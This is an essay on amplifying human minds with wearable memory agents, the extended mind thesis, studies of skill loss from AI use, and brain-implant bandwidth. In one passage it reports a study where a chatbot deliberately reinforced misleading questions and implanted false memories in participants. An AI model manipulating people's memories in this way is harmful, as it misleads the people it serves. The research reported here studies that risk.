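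An informal trial suggested that external memories can feel personal. Three wearers from the same laboratory pooled their notes so that each wearer's agent could bring up what the others had written. They found this unsettling because a colleague's note could fit their own experience so well that they almost mistook it for their own memory, even though they knew they had not written it. Starner called these "shadow memories". He did not measure whether they helped anyone's work.

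Steve Mann, the other best-known pioneer, was more interested in changing what he saw. He started as a teenager in Canada with equipment that, according to MIT Technology Review's *From the Editor in Chief*, blistered his feet and made people cross the street to avoid him. In MIT Technology Review's *Cyborg Seeks Community*, Mann described blocking out advertisements and freezing the motion of car wheels to count the bolts. While cycling, he could feel the traffic behind him as pressure on his back.

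Mann also wrote that a physicist once credited him with the intelligence of a dozen experts in the field, and that a few minutes later someone else took him to be mentally handicapped. This passage, reprinted in MIT Technology Review's *From Our Archive Wearable Computing Long Before Google Glass* (2013), is probably the closest any wearer came to claiming superhuman intelligence. But the physicist was judging answers that Mann and his computer gave together, while the other person was seeing how dividing his attention impaired him.

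### Why wearables did not spread

Sandberg writes that wearables did not transform computing in the 1990s because they were cumbersome, took expertise to use, and needed displays that never became widely available. Starner admitted to Thomas in *New Scientist Interview of Thad Starner* that his own display was too obtrusive for some purposes. Few people would learn a new keyboard and wear a screen over one eye to get a useful reminder every day or two.

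Google tried again in 2013 with Glass, a project in which Starner was heavily involved. Glass put a camera and a small display on a light spectacle frame and took voice commands. Google charged early buyers $1,500, stopped selling it to consumers in 2015 and ended the business version in 2023. The price, the short battery life and other people's dislike of the camera hurt it.

By then most of the likely customers also owned a smartphone, and Sandberg suggests that this may have made Glass superfluous. That is plausible, but hard to reconcile with Rhodes and Starner's report that, for their first users, a delay of more than a second or two in opening a document was a serious barrier to regular use. Taking out a phone and typing a question takes longer than that, so glasses should have had a large advantage. Perhaps people do not need reminders so urgently in daily life, or perhaps the reminders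 Glass could offer were not useful enough to justify wearing it.

### Recording a whole life

The Remembrance Agent could find only what somebody had written down. Rhodes himself took about 850 notes on his wearable in four years, or roughly four a week. One alternative is to record everything automatically and decide later what matters.

Around 2000, Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft, began to digitise his papers, photographs and correspondence, and he later added web pages and phone calls. He and his colleagues called the project MyLifeBits and presented it as a fulfilment of the memex.

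Microsoft's researchers also developed the SenseCam, a camera that hung from the wearer's neck and took a picture about every 30 seconds, or whenever its sensors detected a change. At one picture every 30 seconds, a wearer collects about 1,900 pictures in a 16-hour day and about 700,000 in a year. Storage soon became cheap enough to keep them all, but looking through one day's pictures at one a second takes half an hour.

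The most encouraging evidence comes from a 2007 case study by Emma Berry and colleagues of a woman whose memory had been severely damaged by inflammation of the brain. After reviewing SenseCam pictures, she could recall about 80 per cent of recent events, compared with about half after reviewing a written diary, and the benefit lasted for months. The result is impressive, but it comes from one person with an unusually great need.

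The effect on healthy people was weaker. Abigail Sellen, a psychologist at Microsoft, and her colleagues tested the camera on students in the same year. At first the pictures helped the students relive what had happened. Three months later the pictures only helped them work out what they must have been doing.

In 2010 Sellen and Steve Whittaker published a critique arguing that supporters of this approach had concentrated on capturing as much as possible without asking what people wanted to remember, or why. A picture can help someone relive a holiday, but finding a lost document requires a good search, and remembering to buy milk requires a reminder at the right moment. Sellen and Whittaker saw little evidence that people made much use of large archives of their lives. They recommended recording selectively and treating records as cues that work with a person's own memory.

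With language models, part of this criticism no longer applies. People don't need to look through a thousand pictures or listen to a day of conversation if software can find the relevant part. The question of purpose and the problem of choosing the right moment remain.

### How an agent built on a language model remembers

Conversations don't normally change a language model's internal settings, so a personal agent needs separate records to remember its owner. Products differ in the details, but this example shows how a typical system works. Suppose the scientist wears a recorder to a meeting where her team decides to leave out volunteers over 85 because too many of them failed a hearing test.

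1. A microphone captures the conversation.
2. Speech-recognition software turns it into text and labels it with the time and the speakers.
3. A language model shortens an hour of talk to a few sentences, including "Volunteers over 85 excluded because of hearing loss."
4. Another model converts each stored passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the scientist later asks a question, the system converts that too and looks for the closest passages.
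5. The system inserts the best matches into the prompt, which is the text the language model reads before it replies.
6. The model answers, or acts on the information by, for example, correcting the study plan or writing to a colleague.

Searching by meaning removes one of the Remembrance Agent's main weaknesses. Three months after the meeting, the scientist asks, "Why did we drop the oldest group?" Her question shares no important word with the stored sentence, so counting words would not find that sentence.

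Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, which measured how much a passage concerned age, exclusion and food. The question might be (2, 3, 0), the sentence about the volunteers (3, 3, 0) and a note about lunch with some retired colleagues (2, 0, 3). A common measure of similarity multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and divides the total by the length of each list, treated as an arrow in space. This gives 15/(√13 × √18) = 0.98 for the sentence about the volunteers and 4/(√13 × √13) = 0.31 for the note about lunch. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and most have no such clear meaning.

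The system has to choose a few passages because having the model reread the full record for every question would be slow and expensive. Four hours of conversation a day at 150 words a minute comes to 36,000 words, or about 13 million a year.

Each step can also lose information. Suppose, for illustration, that transcription and the final answer are each right 98 per cent of the time, and the summary and the search each preserve the needed fact 90 per cent of the time. The whole chain then succeeds in only about 78 per cent of cases (0.98 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.98), even though every part seems reliable. The failures may also be hard to notice, because a language model that lacks the needed fact may give a plausible answer instead of returning an empty page as a search engine would. Linking each summary to the original recording lets the owner check.

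A language model can also make judgements that the Remembrance Agent left to its user. Rhodes and Starner gave the example of an email about ballroom dancing that brings up an announcement of a dance held six months ago, which is relevant but useless. A language model can compare the dates and leave the announcement out. It can also read the other matches, decide what they imply and act on them, so the owner may no longer make even the last 2 bits of the selection. This makes the agent far more useful, but it also moves the owner closer to the position of the scientist who approves a plan without reading it.

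### Tests of recall and of false memories

In 2024 Pattie Maes, who had supervised Rhodes, and her colleagues Wazeer Zulfikar and Samantha Chan tested Memoro, a descendant of the Remembrance Agent. The device records what its wearer hears, searches the record by meaning and quietly plays a very short answer in the wearer's ear. The wearer can ask a question aloud or just request help, in which case a language model works out from the conversation what they are trying to remember.

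Twenty people used the memory aid Memoro while talking to someone. Because its answers were short, they spent less time dealing with the device. They also felt more confident about what they recalled, and their conversations did not suffer. This is good evidence that such an aid, unlike the wearables of the 1990s, can be discreet enough for ordinary conversation. But the laboratory test was short, and feeling more confident doesn't mean that people remembered more accurately.

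Another system from 2024, OmniQuery, answered questions about people's own photographs and screenshots. Its users judged 71.5 per cent of the answers correct. Today's much stronger models would probably do better, but the remaining errors matter more in a memory aid than in a search engine, because the owner is asking about something they can't remember.

AI can also give people false memories. In a 2024 study, Chan, Maes and colleagues, including the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus, showed 200 people a video of a robbery and then questioned them about it. Some questions were misleading because they assumed details that weren't in the video. One group answered an ordinary questionnaire, and another talked to a language-model chatbot that reinforced their mistakes. A control group got no misleading questions.

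The language-model chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition, and 1.7 times as many as the questionnaire. It misled people in about 36 per cent of their answers to the misleading questions. A week later, the people who had used the chatbot still had just as many false memories, and were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own.

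Pictures can have the same effect. In 2025 many of the same researchers showed people photographs, then showed them either the originals again or versions altered by AI. People who saw short AI-generated videos of the altered photographs had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again.

Neither experiment tested a personal memory aid, and the researchers designed both to mislead. A well-made agent that quotes its owner's records should do much less harm, and could even correct mistakes that people would make without it. The danger comes from agents that summarize records instead of quoting them. The Remembrance Agent showed users their old emails verbatim. If a modern agent's summary wrongly states that a colleague agreed to something, its owner may soon remember the colleague agreeing.

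### Devices in late 2026

Meta now sells something close to what Starner imagined. In September 2026 it presented Muse Charm, a small keychain device listed from $299. The owner presses it once to reach Meta's personal agent, Muse, which takes notes, sets reminders, helps with tasks and learns the owner's preferences over time. Shanklin (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses* that the agent would also run on the company's smart glasses.

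Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, predicted that Muse would become a "personal superintelligence" for billions of people (Fried, 2026, *Meta debuts "Muse Charm," bringing viral assistant to keychain*). The uses on offer, such as Shanklin's example of booking a flight while out jogging, fall far short of superintelligence as Bostrom defined it.

That is convenient, and no device of the 1990s could have done it. But it doesn't make the jogger any better at thinking about flights. The agent does the work while its owner does something else, much as a travel agent would. Muse may well become more intelligent than its owners as Meta's models improve, but as with Vinge's amplified person, most of the gain in intelligence would be in the machine.

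Other companies are also pursuing wearable AI devices. In 2025 Amazon bought Bee, whose wristband listens to conversations and turns them into summaries and to-do lists. That same year, OpenAI agreed to buy io, a hardware company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, and Google announced glasses that run its Gemini models. The technology publication *The Information* also reported in 2025 that Meta was developing glasses with cameras and sensors that could stay on for hours. They might, for example, remind a wearer who was about to leave without the keys. Such glasses would combine the SenseCam's constant recording with an agent that can search the record and choose when to speak.

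So far, these products have a poor record as long-term assistants. The start-up Humane began selling its AI Pin, a $699 assistant that clips onto clothing, in April 2024, and shut down the service it depended on ten months later. Starner's "life-long relationship" would need either a company that lasts as long as its customers or records that they can move to another device. His own records were easy to move because his system kept everything in ordinary text files.

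Kashif (2026), in *Meta Muse Charm*, asked what the keychain gadget will do that other AI devices don't. Its toughest competitor is the phone, since it can run the same kind of agent and most customers already carry one. Rhodes's results suggest that a device that saves even a few seconds might lead people to consult their agents much more often. A researcher could test whether this also improves their memory or their work by giving half of a large group the new device and the other half the same agent on a phone. After several months, she would compare how many promises each half had kept, how accurately they remembered events and how good their work was.

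## What happens to a person's own mind when memory and thinking move into a device?

Someone who uses an agent like Muse every day for ten years will probably remember less without it and get less practice at making plans. Whether she has lost anything depends partly on whether the agent counts as part of her mind. If it does, she has only moved some memories from one part of her mind to another, but if it is just a tool, she has given up those memories and has a device that stores them instead.

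### Otto's notebook

In philosophy, the extended mind thesis is the view that some external objects are literally part of a person's mind. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) is its best-known defence. Clark is listed first because he believed the thesis more strongly than Chalmers did.

Clark and Chalmers started with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Imagining a shape turned by 90 degrees takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, and players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If a future player had a brain implant that turned the image as fast as the computer does, most people would say that the implant's work was part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to treat the same process differently when it happens on a screen.

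Clark later called the general rule the parity principle. Under this principle, something in the world is part of a person's thinking when it does a job that we would readily call part of their thinking if it happened inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers' main example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook and writes down whatever he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because the belief was stored in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, since the entry does for him what memory does for Inga. If he had written "51st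 Street" by mistake, he would have walked to 51st Street, even with his brain in the same state.

For Clark and Chalmers, a notebook is part of a person's mind only if the person relies on it as Otto does. He rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, he can easily find the information in it, and he accepts that information automatically. He also consciously accepted the information once before, when he wrote it down. They were unsure whether this last feature was necessary, and Clark kept only the other three in *Memento's Revenge*. By his test, a book in someone's home library is not part of their mind. Mobile access to Google isn't either, because people don't automatically trust what they find there.

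Clark and Chalmers point out that Inga's memory, like Otto's notebook, is not always available. A surgeon could tamper with her brain, just as a thief could take his notebook, and she can't consult her memory while she is asleep, just as he can't read his notebook in the shower. They argue that what counts in both cases is that the information is usually there when it would be useful.

### Is close use enough?

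In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, the philosophers Adams and Aizawa open their criticism with a joke: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They accuse Clark of assuming that an object must be part of a person's mind if the person uses it closely enough. But nerve cells connect to the muscles they control without being part of them.

Adams and Aizawa think that a process is thinking only if it involves something with a meaning of its own. The ink marks "53rd Street" refer to a street only because English speakers follow a convention, whereas the states of Inga's brain don't get their meaning from any convention. Human memory also follows patterns that notebooks don't. People tend to remember the first and last items on a list better than the middle ones, but Otto's notebook keeps them all equally well.

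Clark replied that a notebook can't think by itself, but neither can a single brain cell. He claims only that the notebook is a working part of a larger system that thinks. He also imagined Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them later. We would surely call this memory, even though the words get their meaning from convention.

This answers the joke about the pencil well, but it doesn't show that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. Whether it is depends on how broadly we use the word "memory". The notebook counts if memory is whatever stores information and makes it available to guide action, but not if memory has to work roughly as it does in human brains. Both sides agree that Otto finds the museum and would be lost without his notes, so learning more about Otto would not settle the argument.

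### Replacing the notebook with an agent

Clark said in an interview, quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, that people would soon routinely extend their minds with more personalised AI systems. He added that the outside information has to be properly integrated with what the brain knows.

An agent in a pair of glasses is at least as easy to consult as Otto's notebook. At first the owner will probably check the agent's answers, much as people check search results. If it is nearly always right, she may stop checking after a few years, and the agent will then meet Clark's condition of trust. Oddly, this means the agent becomes part of her mind when she stops thinking critically about its answers. Otto's trust is easier to justify because he wrote every entry himself, while the agent's owner may never have read the summaries its answers depend on.

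People can miss a change to notes they wrote themselves. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers secretly added a word, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been on the list all along.

One could require the owner to have consciously accepted the information in the past, as Otto did. Without this condition, a person whose agent has a complete medical library might count as having thousands of beliefs about drugs she has never heard of. Clark discusses a similar objection from Terry Dartnall, who said that a chip in his head giving him access to a treatise on nuclear physics still wouldn't make him know nuclear physics. Clark replied that people can learn a Latin text by heart without understanding it, and that this seems to be knowledge of some kind. That may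 be a fair defence of extended memory, but access to information she doesn't understand doesn't make the owner more intelligent.

Agents that act by themselves raise a different problem, because they may do a person's work without extending that person's own ability. In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) discuss AI tools that work so closely with a person's thinking that they extend it, and argue that a tool can do this only if it lacks autonomy. A translator who gives a program a whole novel and gets back a finished translation has handed the work to a separate system. If she goes through the novel with the program and corrects it where she knows it tends to fail, it extends her own ability, and the two together may translate much better than either could alone. People who lose a tool like this lose all of its benefit and sometimes end up worse off than before they had it.

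By this standard, the Remembrance Agent can extend its user's mind, but Muse does not extend its owner's when it books a flight while she is out jogging. Drawing and writing with generative AI are harder to classify. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a new term for these uses, in which the software contributes to what the person intends as well as to how they carry it out.

The parity principle gives supporters of amplification a way to argue that an agent's autonomy doesn't matter. The mathematician Henri Poincaré reported that the key to a problem came to him as he stepped onto a bus, not consciously working on it. We give him the credit, although he had no more control over his unconscious mind than an owner has over an agent that works overnight. But Poincaré's brain could do this only because he had spent years on mathematics, and he was able to check the result afterwards.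 The comparison fails if the agent would have found the same proof for any owner and its actual owner can't follow it.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold point out that the parity principle also offers little guidance about tools that do things no brain could do, because it compares an outside process with one that could happen in a brain. They believe such tools can still extend a mind, but for reasons other than parity. A superintelligent tool would often do things no brain could.

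### When the device is gone

In 2006 Sandberg attended a conference in Beijing, where the authorities had blocked Wikipedia. When the pages failed to load, he realised that he had been checking it almost constantly without noticing. He writes that Wikipedia feels like his own knowledge when he has easy access to it. But in Beijing he lost access only to facts. He still knew what he wanted to look up and could presumably have understood the answer.

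Charles Stross imagined a much greater loss in his science fiction novel *Accelerando* (2005). A thief steals a man's exoself, which has taken over much of his thinking. As Sandberg summarises the story, the man loses his identity and goals, and the thief acquires part of them.

One possible test of whether a person has become superintelligent is to take away her device. Suppose a scientist and her device are superintelligent together, and a thief with no scientific training steals the device. If she can still do everything she did before, because she has learned it all from the device, she is superintelligent herself. If the thief gets the same results from the device, the superintelligence was in the device. If both achieve much less, the ability depended on her and the device together, and it is reasonable to call her superintelligent while she has the device, much as we say that someone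 can read when she has her glasses on.

The thief would probably do well with an agent built on a general-purpose language model. It would be less useful to him than to its owner, because it has adapted to her. But it has mostly learned her preferences and her past, which he would not need to get help with physics.

Supporters of the extended mind could reply that the device was part of the scientist until the thief took it. Even so, most of her extended mind would be a machine. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that the organism "remains the core and currently the most active element" of extended thinking. The word "currently" leaves open the possibility that this will change, and the same article considers the reverse case, in which people extend a machine's thinking. If a machine does nearly all the work and consults the scientist once a day, the whole system is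 no more her extended mind than a company is its receptionist's. So the thesis allows a person with tools to be superintelligent, but only if she still does a substantial part of the thinking.

### What can people still do without the tool?

Whether or not a device counts as part of the mind, its user has to think and remember without it when the battery runs out. Psychologists call handing a mental task to a tool "cognitive offloading". To judge its effects, we need to know how well people perform with and without the tool, and how much they learn over time.

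Suppose two students both score 60 on a test without help. One spends a year working with AI, then scores 90 with it and 65 without it. The other spends the year practising alone and scores 75. The AI has greatly improved the first student's work, and she has not lost any skill. But her score without it is 10 points lower than it probably would have been if she had practised alone.

Betsy Sparrow and colleagues published the best-known experiments on memory in 2011, long before chatbots. In one, 60 students typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. The students who expected erasure remembered more of the statements, whether or not the researchers had asked them to memorise them. In another experiment, 32 people remembered which folder a statement was in 49 per cent of the time, but recalled only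 23 per cent of the statements.

Sparrow and her colleagues also reported that hard questions make people think of computers. They gave 46 students difficult trivia questions and then asked them to name the colours of printed words. The students were slower on words like "Google", as if the meaning distracted them. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated this experiment with more people in 2018 and did not find the effect.

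This failure doesn't count against the typing experiment. In 2021 Joel Schooler and Benjamin Storm reproduced its result, but only when people had reason to think the computer saved files reliably. People seem to put less effort into remembering what they expect to be able to look up. This is usually sensible, and it doesn't mean their memories have got worse.

In a 2025 study, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT divided 54 people into three equal groups to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Scalp electrodes showed that connectivity between brain regions was weakest in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group had trouble quoting from their own essays, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

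Critics objected that the sample was small, especially in the final session, where 18 people switched between using ChatGPT and writing unaided, and they questioned the analysis of the brain recordings. Weaker connectivity may only mean that people were making less effort, and it is not surprising that they couldn't quote sentences a chatbot had written. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people think less about an essay while ChatGPT is helping them, but weak evidence that they think less well afterwards.

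### Trials that took the AI away

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and another with a tutor version that used hints from teachers and was instructed not to give away the answer. A third group had only their books and notes.

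The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, and the tutor raised them by 127 per cent. The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so their higher practice scores did not measurably improve what they could do alone.

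Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar trial with 52 programmers who knew Python. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind the library, reading code and finding errors. The AI group scored 17 per cent lower, or about two grades, and was not significantly faster at the tasks.

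Some of the programmers spent a lot of time talking to the assistant, which cancelled out much of the time it saved. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a far weaker model than the ones available now. A current model would probably save more time, but people would still have to study the code to learn from it.

Both trials tested people who were learning something new. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested people on fractions, which most adults have met before. The researchers gave 354 people 12 problems and let some people get answers from GPT-5. They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

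These figures exaggerate the effect. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could pass by getting answers from the AI. In a second experiment with 667 people, the researchers based exclusions on an unaided pretest. The gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. This smaller gap is more believable, and it is still notable after about 15 minutes of work. But people are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in that time, so the gap may reflect annoyance at losing the AI, or a lack of warm-up, as much as any loss of ability.

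A study of doctors gives more reason to worry about people losing skills they already have. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four clinics in Poland that had introduced AI to help find bowel growths that can turn into cancer. They compared 1,443 examinations that experienced doctors did without the AI. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before the clinics introduced it, but in only 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards.

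That is a fall of about a fifth, and missing these growths can be fatal. However, the researchers did not randomly assign clinics to get the AI, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. They also did not test whether the doctors' performance recovered after a few weeks without AI. If it did, the doctors had become less attentive but had not permanently lost a skill.

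### Which ways of using AI preserve skill?

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| How programmers used the AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 minutes | 65% |
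| Had it write all the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the work | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |

The programmers in the top three rows scored much higher, even though some of them let the AI write their code. They took only a few minutes longer than those who had it write everything. In its account of the study, the AI company Anthropic attributes stronger mastery to using the assistant to build understanding as well as to produce code. But each row describes only a handful of people, and the 86 per cent comes from two. The programmers also chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been more skilled or more curious to begin with.

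Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger group. In their second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. When they later worked on their own, they solved 65 per cent of the problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints or clarifications and 77 per cent for the control group.

People who had access to the AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89 per cent, much more than the control group, although neither group had help from AI. The AI can't have caused that difference, so it probably reflects the kind of people who chose not to use it. The same problem affects the comparison between answers and hints, even though all the groups had similar pretest scores. Bastani's trial provides stronger evidence because the researchers decided which students got the tutor.

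The amount of independent work people do may matter more than how often they ask for help. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve puzzles by putting six objects in order using logical clues. They worked alone at first. For the next 20 minutes, some could ask a simulated AI to reveal the correct position of one object at a time. They earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point for each request. Everyone then worked alone again.

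All three groups got better at the puzzles with practice. Between the first and last stages, people who never had access to the AI improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. People with cheap help therefore improved about a third less than people with no help. This difference is only suggestive statistically, but it is similar to the example of the two students.

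Wu and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate each person's underlying ability. People who spent a larger share of their time working before they asked for help improved more. After accounting for this, the number of requests made no clear difference. This supports trying the problem first and asking for help later. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long each person tried alone, so more determined people may have both waited longer and learned more.

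These experiments lasted minutes or hours, while someone might use a personal agent for decades. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggested that AI was replacing their practice generally improved more slowly, except among those who had also qualified for elite contests. This could mean that strong programmers know how to learn from AI, or that contests without AI select the people who do.

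There is less evidence about the wider population. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale, because controlled studies that measure learning are small, and records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't measure what they learn. That is fair, but the trials give good reason to expect people to learn less when they use AI mainly to get answers.

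This creates a problem for designers of wearable agents, because the main advantage of these agents over a phone is that they take less effort to consult. In the puzzle experiment, people asked for help about twice as often when it took little effort to get, an average of 6.7 times compared with 3.3. An agent that answers at once, or before its owner has asked, removes even that small effort. It could instead wait for its owner to try first, or begin with a hint, but many owners would find this irritating when they are trying to catch a train.

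A loss of skill could also weaken Engelbart's loop. If programmers can no longer find the errors in their tools' work, they will be less able to build the next set of tools. Better AI could take over building them too, and progress might even speed up, but it would then depend less and less on the people the tools were supposed to amplify.

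## Could brain interfaces remove the bottleneck between person and machine?

An agent in a pair of glasses may answer at once, but its owner still has to make a request and then hear or read the reply. A brain-computer interface could skip both steps, because it reads signals from the brain, or writes signals to it, without using muscles or senses. Elon Musk co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, partly because he believed healthy people would need such a link to keep up with AI.

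### The argument for a faster link

The blogger Tim Urban interviewed Musk and set out his reasoning in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017). Musk thinks of the mind as having a limbic layer that produces hunger and fear, a cortex that reasons, and a third, digital layer that phones and computers already provide. He considers the link to this digital layer far too slow, especially for sending information out of the brain, since people work their phones with two thumbs. He told Urban that if talking to people takes too long, "the AI is just going to go by itself".

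Musk expects the AI's answers to feel like the owner's own thoughts if the link is fast enough. Just as people say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry", they would say "I got it" when their AI solved a problem. He makes a separate claim that this closeness would make AI less dangerous.

Urban asked whether a very good implant would be enough, given how much faster computers are. Musk admitted that it would not solve every problem, but called more bandwidth "directionally correct". That is a good reply only if people keep getting closer to matching computers' pace as bandwidth grows, rather than gaining nothing after the first small increase.

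Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, used the idea more loosely in *The Merge* (2017). He wrote that people had already begun to merge with machines, because phones tell them what to do and search engines decide what they think. On this view, merging doesn't require electrodes, and people could also do it by becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". This kind of merger is much easier to achieve, but letting a search engine decide what you think does not obviously make you more intelligent.

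The inventor Ray Kurzweil wants to enlarge the brain. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that during the 2030s tiny robots in the blood vessels of the brain will connect its outer layer, the neocortex, to simulated neurons in the cloud. He compares this to the growth of the neocortex during human evolution, and he credits that growth with language and art. His argument depends on what the simulated neurons would add to the brain, whereas Musk's depends mainly on the speed of the link.

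### How much information passes through the link?

English carries much less information than its length suggests. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits. But anyone who reads "the patient was unable to spea" can guess the next letter, so that letter adds almost no information. On average, a character of English carries about one bit. A word is about six characters long, including the space, so a person who produces 40 words a minute produces 40 × 6 ÷ 60 = 4 characters a second, or about 4 bits a second.

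| Channel | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 40 | 4 |
| Speaking | 150 | 15 |
| Reading | 250 | 25 |
| Vinge's crude implant | 1,000 | 100 |
| Vinge's link through the optic nerve | 10 million | 1 million |

The first three rows partly support Musk's complaint, because people take in text about six times as fast as they type it. But most of this gap comes from the keyboard. Without surgery, a person can transmit text nearly four times as fast by dictating instead of typing.

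The last two rows convert figures Vinge gave in 1993 into words. He thought a crude link of 100 bits a second might not need precisely placed electrodes, because the brain could learn to use whatever connections it got. Even this would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick items from menus. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, enough to send the text of *War and Peace* in under four seconds. To build it, engineers would have to understand the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision.

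Vinge expected that adding a fast channel while keeping all the brain's existing ones would be far harder still. He was certain that simply putting a grid of receivers into an adult brain would not work. The brain might have to develop with the grid already in place, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos.

### Is the limit in the fingers or in the brain?

In people who can see, the optic nerve can already carry up to 100 million bits a second, a hundred times Vinge's figure, according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). Yet people read at about 25 bits a second. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that the limit lies inside the brain, and that human behaviour runs at only about 10 bits a second.

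"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" counts only information that changes the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. By this measure, an expert typist at 120 words a minute produces about 10 bits a second, assuming five characters per word.

To rule out slow fingers as the explanation, "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" examines tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a player who identifies the right one takes in about 65 bits. A recent record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Another champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards, which has about 2²²⁶ possibilities, in 12.74 seconds, or nearly 18 bits a second. The players barely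 moved while studying, yet their rates were not much higher than the typist's.

The figure of 10 bits a second is only a rough average. Zheng and Meister's table includes 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 39 for speech in 17 languages and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. But even if the limit were 50 bits a second, people could communicate only about three times as fast as they ordinarily speak. That would be a useful gain, but far short of the million bits a second that Vinge had in mind. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

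Suppose our scientist needs 24 seconds to decide what to ask her agent, and her request is 40 words long. Typing it takes 60 seconds and saying it takes 16. The agent replies with 1,000 words, which take her four minutes to read. The whole exchange lasts 324 seconds if she types and 280 if she speaks. An implant that sent her request instantly would cut the exchange to 264 seconds, only 6 per cent less than if she spoke. To save much more, the implant would have to make her understand the answer faster.

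### Could an implant put knowledge straight into the brain?

Urban discussed this with the writer Ramez Naam, who distinguished several levels of access to information. At one level, a person knows any fact the moment she wants it. At the highest, she could download *Moby Dick* and have opinions about its themes, as if she had read it. Naam thought this would take a very long time, if it ever happened. Getting facts faster would not bring her much closer to that level.

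Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why skills would be especially hard to transfer. A pianist's skill depends on the size of her hands, how her muscles respond and the corrections she makes when she hears a wrong note. If an implant copied her brain activity into someone else's brain, that activity would not fit the other person's hands. Jiang thinks that stimulation might speed up practice but could not replace it. He leaves open whether an implant could write facts and abstract ideas into a brain, and no experiment has come close to doing so.

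### What might a faster link still be good for?

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called Zheng and Meister's findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but noted that unconscious processes such as walking might run much faster (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). This possibility matters for artificial limbs. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calculates that just describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 groups of joints, 10 positions for each and 10 updates a second. Speed in unconscious processes matters much less for planning an experiment, which is not one of them.

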